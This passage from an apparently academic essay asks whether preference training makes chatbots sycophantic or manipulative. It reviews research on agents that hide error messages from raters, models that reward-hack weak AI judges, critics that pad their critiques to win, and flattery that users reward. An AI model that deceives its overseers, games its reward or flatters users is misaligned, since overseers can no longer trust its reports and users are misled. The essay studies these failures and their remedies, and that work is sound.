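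Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of what a system does when it behaves according to $\pi$, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average value that the rater thinks it has. Training on her choices maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Sometimes she overestimates the value and sometimes she underestimates it, and if $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ are the average sizes of these errors, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

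Suppose that training finds the behaviour that looks best to the rater, that a different behaviour is actually best, and that neither is best by both standards. The trained behaviour then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one. This is possible under the equation only if the rater overestimates the trained behaviour more than the best one, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the system sacrifices some true performance to make a good impression. They prove that at least one must occur, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

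In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation fails and the rater sees no error, she may think the agent never attempted it, which she considers better than a failure. Unless she is suspicious enough, training teaches the agent to hide its errors. On the selected-effects theory, the function of the extra command is to make the log look clean. In their example of overjustification, a program installs silently when all goes well. A distrustful rater takes silence to mean the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to print a long report that she would rather not read.

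Only deceptive inflation supports the charge of indifference to reasons, because an overjustifying chatbot gives people accurate information, though more of it than is worthwhile for them. The theorem describes only the form failure takes when training goes wrong because of raters' partial view, so it doesn't show that approval training always goes wrong. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would give correct feedback even without watching it. Real raters don't have that knowledge, and expertise in the subject doesn't replace it. A nurse who knows everything about antibiotics may still be unable to tell from a transcript whether the chatbot really checked the medical website it cites.

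If developers know what raters see and what they conclude from it, they can try to infer from the ratings what the raters value. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed, and the corrected method found the best behaviour in three. They also prove that in some situations very different values would produce exactly the same ratings, so no algorithm could use the ratings alone to determine which values the raters hold.

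### Giving raters a better view

Developers can also give raters more information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of advice after the rater had learned how it turned out. Their chatbots advised shoppers who wanted, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the full list of features. In ordinary RLHF, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended, when her opinion of the television still depended on what the chatbot had told her. In RLHS, a simulation first showed her what she had bought. She then knew the television's actual resolution, so raising false hopes no longer earned the chatbot a better rating.

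The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who gave them almost the same rating at the end of the conversation, 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary RLHF and 3.69 for the version with hindsight. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating for ordinary RLHF fell to 2.65, while the rating for the version with hindsight barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item, was 64% with ordinary RLHF and 23% with hindsight. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1, the average score was −0.16 with ordinary RLHF and 0.43 with hindsight.

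This strongly supports the idea that what approval selects for depends on when raters give it. However, another language model stood in for the raters during training, and people took part only in the test. It is also much easier to check whether a television has 8K resolution than to learn from how a cold turns out. The user with the antibiotics will probably recover within ten days whatever she takes. If she rates the chatbot then, she may well give it credit for encouraging her. Hindsight helps her judge the advice only if she also learns what would have happened without the pills.

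Expert raters don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated chatbots' answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for how well the answers handled boundaries was 0.087, which means roughly that differences between the answers accounted for only 9% of the variation in ratings. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Perhaps each expert was responding to real reasons but weighing them differently. An average of their scores would still not reflect any one expert's judgment, so a chatbot trained on it wouldn't be following any expert's reasons.

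Some ratings may not express a settled judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Approval can track reasons indirectly only if raters have reasons for their choices, and raters who make up a preference may have none.

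AI assistance is another way to improve raters' judgment. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI judges grade stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without comments from an AI critic. In three of the five model pairings, the critic made the judge more accurate, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement without checking it. The critic's comments helped when the judge treated them as claims to verify.

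Training tests a judge harder than a single round of marking does, because the model keeps adapting to the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on hard maths problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge didn't see, so they could check whether its verdicts were right. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with a verifiable reward.

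These judges were AI models, so the result may not carry over to people. The critic was also trained to win the judge's approval. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining some errors properly.

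## The case that the carelessness is the developers', not the model's

It would be odd to blame Google DeepMind's AI critic for padding its critiques. The researchers rewarded it for convincing a judge that favoured length, so it was up to them to notice and fix the problem.

A third position treats chatbots as instruments, which can be badly made without being indifferent to anything. On this view, any carelessness about users' reasons belongs to the people who decided to train on approval.

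### Accounts on which the model doesn't manipulate

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, defended what he calls the Mistake Account in a 2025 book. He thinks manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Some manipulators trick the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. Others pressure the target into acting against her better judgment, as when a teenager nags a parent into buying a new phone. Noggle counts giving in as a mistake, so his account covers both.

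Suppose the chatbot tells the user with the cold that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and does so only because raters liked corrections. She makes no mistake, so on Noggle's account she hasn't been manipulated, whatever explains the answer. The same goes for the voters whose politician argues well in order to win.

If the chatbot congratulates her instead, she may well end up more mistaken than before. But Noggle's original 1996 theory also required an attempt to lead someone astray, and Klenk reads the later versions as still focused on intention. He objects that they would then miss manipulation by a system that has no intentions. In the encyclopedia, Noggle sets out several possible answers for algorithms without choosing one.

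Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo also build intention into their definitions. In a 2018 chapter, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Renzo wrote in 2025 that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. A chatbot that got the user to leave the pills alone merely by sounding like a doctor would have led her to do the right thing for the wrong reason, but it would fit Renzo's definition only if it meant to interfere with her reasoning. Even if approval training gives a model something like intentions, they might only be intentions to please.

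Renzo adds that a manipulator uses the target's own ability to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. A company has ends, such as keeping its subscribers, but developers seldom intend their users to reason badly. On a strict reading of these accounts, then, nobody manipulates the user, even if the company could easily have foreseen that its chatbot's flattery would lead her into an error.

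Marcia Baron's account avoids this result. She argues that manipulation requires only "a combination of intent and recklessness", in which someone aims to get another person to do what she wants and is reckless about how. The encyclopedia similarly suggests that an algorithm can be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. This is the simplest form of the third position, which still requires a human mind but not a plan to deceive.

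### Judging the effect on the user

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines both terms without reference to the mental states of the machine or its makers. On his account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think about it. It is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

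Suppose the user is 70% confident that antibiotics will help but would be only 5% confident after reading the medical evidence. Praise that raises her confidence to 85% is deceptive on this definition. Tarsney suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a general measure of distance between beliefs. Here, the divergence of her actual belief from her informed one grows from 0.96 to 1.61.

But the praise isn't manipulative with respect to taking the pills, because she had already decided to take them. For choices, Tarsney compares what someone does after hearing the statement with what she would have done if the speaker hadn't intervened, and here the two are the same. So flattery that merely keeps people on a bad course doesn't count as manipulation under his definition, though approval training could easily produce a lot of it. Comparing the praise with a better answer instead of with silence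 would risk making any answer less helpful than the best one count as manipulative.

The standard is also odd because people under semi-ideal conditions needn't reason well. If the user would still trust antibiotics after reading everything, a chatbot that talked her out of it by telling her the truth would count as deceiving her. Tarsney makes the standard depend on the person because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe. This drawback seems acceptable for most questions of fact, but someone who thinks deception has to do with truth won't want to accept it.

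Because Tarsney's definitions concern effects, they can't show that a developer was careless. But a careful developer can apply them by measuring what people believe before and after a conversation, and what they would endorse once informed. He estimates that testing one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so he wants other AI systems to do much of it.

An easier method is to compare a chatbot's claims with documents instead of with people's informed beliefs. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a way to audit chatbots, defines deception as material misrepresentation relative to the facts and documents the auditors treat as correct. The definition leaves out intent because auditors can't identify it from a transcript. An auditor using medical guidance as the standard could mark down the congratulation for treating the pills' benefit as settled, without asking what the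 chatbot or its makers intended.

### Functions that nobody intended

The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson explain how manipulation could arise without a human manipulator. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, to the engineer's surprise, the algorithm shows American users of every political persuasion videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are horrified but can't look away, so both groups score highly.

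The algorithm bypasses these viewers' rational decision-making, but that alone doesn't make it manipulative, because many harmless things do the same. In another of their examples, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors therefore also require that the tendency to bypass people's reasoning help explain why the behaviour occurs. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching by bypassing their reasoning, whereas the stranger's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

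This is close to the selected-effects theory of function, and it carries over to approval training. If flattery wins good ratings by getting people to stop thinking critically, and training makes flattery more common for that reason, the chatbot manipulates its users even if everyone at the company meant well. The explanation about viruses isn't manipulative, even if the chatbot gives it only because raters approved, because it doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. On this point Pepp and her co-authors are more lenient than Klenk.

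They also disagree with the third position about who the manipulator is. They say it is the algorithm itself. But they think companies are obliged to take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems, so the algorithm can be the manipulator while the company is responsible for releasing it.

Klenk focuses on the owner in his example of the automatic A/B test, where software installs whichever web page sells best. Suppose an online shop's winning page signs customers up for a monthly charge unless they untick a small box, and the owner never looks at the page. On Klenk's view, her indifference to the method can make her a manipulator. Although she didn't plan the means, the effect was no accident, because she was aiming for higher sales.

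One could say that the page manipulates the customers or that the owner manipulates them through the page. The difference matters if the owner is careful. Suppose she reviews every winning page and removes the tricks she finds, but misses one that is too subtle for any reasonable review to catch. On the view of Pepp and her co-authors, the page still manipulates people, even though the owner has not been careless.

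The case of her customers is less clear. In his 2022 chapter, Klenk separates manipulating from being manipulated, and argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. If Iago had been a cyborg, Othello would still have had the same complaint. So a chatbot that has no mind could manipulate the behaviour of the user with the cold, in Klenk's sense, if its influence violated something she was entitled to. A company's careless choice of objective might be such a violation. But Klenk also thinks that technology can bring about injustices whatever its capacities, which leaves open whether a user could be manipulated when the company did nothing wrong.

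Jongepier and Klenk's *Online Manipulation: Charting the Field* gives the company's attitude a smaller role. It lists an organization's moral compass among the "aggravating factors" that can make online manipulation more effective, more harmful or harder to avoid. That fits the view that a company's carelessness makes manipulation worse but isn't what makes something manipulative.

### When choosing an objective is careless

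A fair standard for judging the developers would resemble the one for negligence. They are careless if they could have foreseen that training on approval would damage users' reasoning, had a workable alternative, and didn't check whether the damage was happening. A chatbot that sometimes flatters people isn't enough to show that its developers were careless, because every training objective is imperfect.

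The harm has to be to people's reasoning because chatbots can also do other kinds of harm, such as the medical error of giving an outdated dose. When a chatbot praises every plan, users can no longer rely on its praise to judge whether a plan is any good. Developers can foresee this once they know that raters sometimes miss errors and tend to like agreement or polish. They don't need to predict which answers will go wrong, just as the shop owner doesn't need to predict which trick will sell best.

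Developers also have alternatives, such as collecting ratings after people learn how the advice turned out, giving raters a critic's comments or telling them to score only the reasons. Tarsney proposes training a system to check other models' statements by rewarding it when its effect on people's beliefs matches the result of a long inquiry. These methods cost more than asking people which answer they prefer, and it isn't careless to reject a precaution that costs far more than it could save. American judges sometimes use a rule of thumb that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, which says that someone is negligent if

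$$B < P L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 leads to a loss of \$1,000. Over a billion conversations the losses come to \$10 million, so it would be negligent to skip a \$2 million test that would prevent half of them. The figures are invented, but they show why a company with hundreds of millions of users has to worry about rare failures. The rule works less well for damage to people's reasoning, which has no obvious price and which the victims may never notice.

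The last condition probably matters most. A developer that foresaw the problem and kept using approval training hasn't been careless about users if its tests reliably caught flattering models before release. But one that saw the flattery in its tests and released the model anyway has done something worse than being careless, because it knew what it was exposing people to. Tests also do little to protect users if the results can't delay a release. OpenAI's launch of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is an obvious case to judge by this standard.

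Suppose two companies train identical chatbots on identical ratings. One tests thoroughly for flattery but misses a subtle kind that nobody yet knows how to detect, while the other never tests. Users get the same answers from both chatbots, but only the second company is careless. If manipulation depends on the developers' carelessness, then only the second company's users are manipulated. That seems wrong, since both groups of users are influenced in the same way, although it does seem right to blame only the second company. The third position is more convincing if it addresses only who is responsible and leaves the nature of the influence to the other two positions.

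### Ratings as a proxy

Developers can reply that they want good answers and use ratings as a reasonable proxy. They would rather measure quality directly, but nobody knows how to do that for most questions. On this view, they resemble a school that asks pupils whether a teacher explains things clearly, because the school cares about teaching and pupils know something about it.

This is a good reply to Klenk's criterion as applied to the company. If developers chose ratings because people tend to approve of answers that give them good reasons, then the aim of revealing reasons partly explains their choice. The shop owner in the A/B test can't say this, because she wanted sales all along and never used them as a stand-in for informed customers.

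But a proxy can be reasonable for one purpose and not for another. Most people can judge whether a recipe is easy to follow, but few can judge an explanation of a drug interaction. Watching time is some evidence of interest, so the imaginary Instagram engineer was not obviously careless to start with it, but it would have been careless to keep using it after the insurrection videos appeared. A company also has commercial reasons to use ratings. They cost little to collect, and an answer that users like may bring them back, which earns the company money whether or not the answer was sound. We learn more about a company's aims from what it does when popular answers turn out to be inaccurate than from its stated reasons for adopting the proxy.

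### Written rules against flattery

Developers can also point out that approval is only one of their signals and that they have written rules against its side effects. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It also says the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't vary with how the user phrases the question, and it forbids steering users by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts.

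Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closer still to Klenk's idea of revealing reasons. It allows Claude to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving good arguments, and "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant", but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. A company that successfully trained a model on this rule would select for much the same thing that the criterion requires.

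Rules like these show that a company cares to some extent about users' reasons. They also show that it foresaw the problem, so it can no longer plead ignorance if its chatbot flatters people. How much they protect users depends on how strongly they affect training. Suppose a company adds a second score for following its rules, and on this score the correction about antibiotics beats the congratulation by one point. The congratulation is still about 1.1 points ahead on approval. If the company gives the rule score a weight of $w$, the congratulation's total lead is

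$$1.1 - w.$$

With no rule score, strong optimization at $\beta = 0.2$ produced 243 congratulations for every correction. Setting $w = 0.5$ cuts that to about 20, which is a large change in the odds, but the typical user still hears congratulations. With $w = 1.5$, corrections outnumber congratulations by about seven to one. Both companies could publish the same rule, and an outsider who read it couldn't tell which of them had trained the chatbot.

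The company also needs a grader that can recognize a breach of the rule. If its graders favor agreement as the raters do, the second score will repeat the first. And if people are as bad at spotting manipulation as Klenk suspects, a language model that learned to grade from their judgments might be bad at it too. So written rules count against a charge of carelessness mainly when the company also tests whether its models follow them.

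### What the law asks

Lawmakers have had to decide whether a machine's behavior can count as manipulation if no one intended it. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed defining deception by an AI system as an "intentional act" that creates a false or misleading impression. Yet one of its examples is a system that earns reward by making its overseer believe it has reached its goal, and ordinary training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

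Article 5 of the final Act, in force since February 2025, bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. "Purposefully" suggests intention, but "or the effect" means that a company needn't have aimed to distort behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, it needn't have intended the harm either. The preamble makes some allowance for distortions that result from outside factors the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control, but a company would find it hard to describe its own choice of training objective that way.

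Even so, the ban would hardly cover the user with the cold. She had already decided to take the antibiotics, so the chatbot didn't lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply. The ban is better suited to a chatbot that talks someone out of medication she needs. Much of the flattery that approval training might encourage consists of agreeing with people, but the Act, like Tarsney's definition of manipulation, mainly covers influence that changes what they do.

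American consumer law depends less on intention. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the injury isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The unfairness test is similar to the standard for carelessness, since it also weighs the harm against what the company would have to give up. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm before and after release.

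In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that such outputs might break state laws, and asked the companies to test models for them before release and to let independent auditors look for them.

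## Whether preference training rewards agreement over truth

The attorneys general complained about answers that had already reached the public. Whether approval training produces such answers depends on how often raters prefer an agreeable but wrong answer to a sound correction.

### What raters prefer

Much of the research on this goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on four tasks. When a user asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, the assistants were more positive if she said she liked it and more negative if she said she didn't. When she replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If she tentatively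 suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If she credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the attribution.

The poems are the most telling case because the researchers used only poems whose real author each assistant could name, so we know the assistants weren't repeating the mistake out of ignorance. This matters because Klenk's counterfactual test requires us to hold fixed what a model has learned.

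None of this shows that ratings caused the behaviour, so Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature helped an answer win. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry rule, with a sum over features in place of the difference in scores:

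$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of comparisons it hadn't seen, about as many as a large preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

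A critic of approval training can point out that these effects hold when everything else, including truthfulness, is equal. If two answers are equally truthful and raters favour the one that fits what the user already thinks, they are rewarding something other than reasons. However, the feature lumps beliefs together with preferences. When a vegetarian asks for a recipe, a vegetarian one matches her preferences and is also a better answer to her question.

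The researchers then tested whether sycophantic answers could score higher than truthful ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for comment. To make the sycophantic answer convincing, they used the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their pride was not at stake.

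Both sides can cite this experiment. The preference model usually scored the true answer higher once it came with an explanation, as we would expect if approval rewards reasons. But the explained corrections also contained more material than the bare ones, so the model may have been rewarding elaboration. People also most need correcting on the hard misconceptions. Because a preference model gives each answer a fixed score, a figure of 45% means that training would favour the false answer over the explained correction on nearly half of the hardest ones.

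*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study at Meta, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. A language model graded tens of thousands of answers from three collections of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

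| Collection and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In two of the three collections, it is stronger when the user is right about a fact than when she is wrong about a moral or personal matter, while in Chatbot Arena the reverse is true. So it is too simple to say that chatbots learn flattery from people who like it.

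Even if raters reward agreement only when it is deserved, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to favor agreement itself. If users are usually right, agreeable answers are usually true, much as the small balls in Sober's size-sorting toy all happened to be green. The raters may have chosen those answers for being true, but the training data record only which answer won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the comparisons to test it.

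### How training magnifies a small lead

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization magnifies a weak preference for agreement. Here it is easier to replace the penalty weight $\beta$ with its inverse, $k = 1/\beta$, which rises with optimization pressure. (Shapira and colleagues call this inverse $\beta$, so their $\beta = 5$ is the 0.2 of the earlier examples.)

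Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let $w = e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Training to the optimum reweights the starting model's answers by $w$, as in the earlier examples, so the rate of agreement afterwards is $\mathbb{E}[Aw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where the averages run over those answers. Subtracting the original rate gives

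$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Aw]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high weights among the answers that the starting model already gives. When pressure is weak, $w$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the change is approximately

$$k\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and $\Delta$ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. This is the mean-gap condition. Under weak pressure, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers earn more on average and shrinks if corrections do.

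Suppose the starting model endorses the belief that antibiotics cure colds in 40% of its responses, and every endorsement earns 0.1 more reward than every correction. With a lead that small, raters choose the endorsement in only 52.5% of comparisons. The model endorses the belief 52% of the time at $k = 5$ and 83% of the time at $k = 20$. If corrections earn 0.1 more instead, the rate falls to 29% at $k = 5$ and 8% at $k = 20$.

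Leads in real preference data can be larger. When two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.36. With that lead, the rate would rise from 40% to 80% at $k = 5$. But this average includes many claims on which the user was right, so the lead for false beliefs could be smaller, or negative.

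The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. A model that endorses the false belief only 2% of the time rises to about 3% at $k = 5$, so a model that is already reliably correct has some protection against its raters' preferences. At $k = 20$, however, the model that started at 2% reaches 13%. Shapira and colleagues' claim that confidence in the starting model effectively eliminates amplification is therefore true only under moderate pressure.

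Under strong training pressure, average rewards can fail to predict which responses become more common. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 5. The corrections average only 0.5. At $k = 0.1$, endorsements rise from 40% to 41%, as the mean-gap condition predicts. At $k = 1$, they fall to 10% because training strongly favors the rare high-scoring correction. Occasional flattery with a very high score would have the opposite effect.

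Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by having a model write $N$ answers and showing the user only the one with the highest reward. If $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, that answer beats $N-1$ rivals with probability $U^{N-1}$. The rate of agreement then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1}).$$

If a system keeps only the highest-scoring of 16 answers, an answer that scores better than 90% of possible answers is kept about one time in five, and a middling one about three times in 100,000. Whether this selection favors agreement therefore depends on how common agreement is among the very highest-scoring answers.

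Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The answers meant to support the user scored higher on average on 30–40% of the prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, sycophancy rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

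The figure of 30–40% is less certain than the prediction about direction. The instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth, so the reward models may have partly rewarded an encouraging style. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The largest reward model had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than some that companies use.

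Still, suppose agreement leads by 0.1 on 35% of questions and trails by 0.1 on the rest, and a model initially agrees 40% of the time on both groups. At $k = 20$ it agrees 83% of the time on the first group and 8% on the second. Its overall rate falls to about 34%, even though it has become twice as likely to endorse a mistake on the first group. A company that measured only the average would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

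This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized more strongly for preference-model scores. When they used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

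In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the preference model to pick the best one. It picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, because the model had written at least one truthful answer to each of the other misconceptions. The preference model chose truthful answers more often when the researchers added a line in which the user asked for the truth, so it could partly distinguish them from sycophantic ones.

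### Where the lead comes from

The reward gap has to come from comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average them:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, $B$ equals the average reward gap $\Delta$. If the fit is poor, $B$ guarantees that agreement earns more reward only when it is large enough to outweigh the errors.

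Agreement can win most comparisons and still become rarer under weak optimization. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, so weak optimization makes it rarer. Raters' strong dislike of obvious flattery can thus partly offset their preference for the subtle kind. But under strong optimization, the model would learn to avoid the fawning answers and keep the tactful ones.

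Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they might share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief, which involves no taste for flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as users do when they click thumbs-up. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, and their strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and Chatbot Arena's overall gap is slightly smaller than HH-RLHF's.

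The theory also suggests a repair. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights $w$ of agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief is to subtract

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the antibiotics example, $\lambda$ is exactly 0.1, the whole advantage of agreeing. The rate then stays at 40%, so the penalty prevents training from making the model worse but does nothing about the sycophancy it started with. It also requires a detector that can recognize both a false belief and an endorsement of it, including endorsement by omission. The researchers didn't test their version, though Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that penalizing agreement can reduce sycophancy.

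Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, they then trained copies of a small Llama model with either a rubric that favoured the value or one that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites.

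The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. But the difference appeared for all 20 of the selected values and was still growing when training stopped. Here the preference for agreement came from a written instruction, which a developer could have read before training began. This makes it easier to call the developer careless than when the bias is hidden in thousands of individual choices.

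### How sycophantic current models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because the messages were meant to be difficult. Several of the companies have also released newer models since. But if all 14 models had some preference training, as seems likely, the range shows that such training doesn't by itself determine how sycophantic a model will be.

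Like Gorin's politician, the models adapted what they endorsed to their audience. They agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user raised the overall rate by seven percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The user's own profile made every model more sycophantic, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

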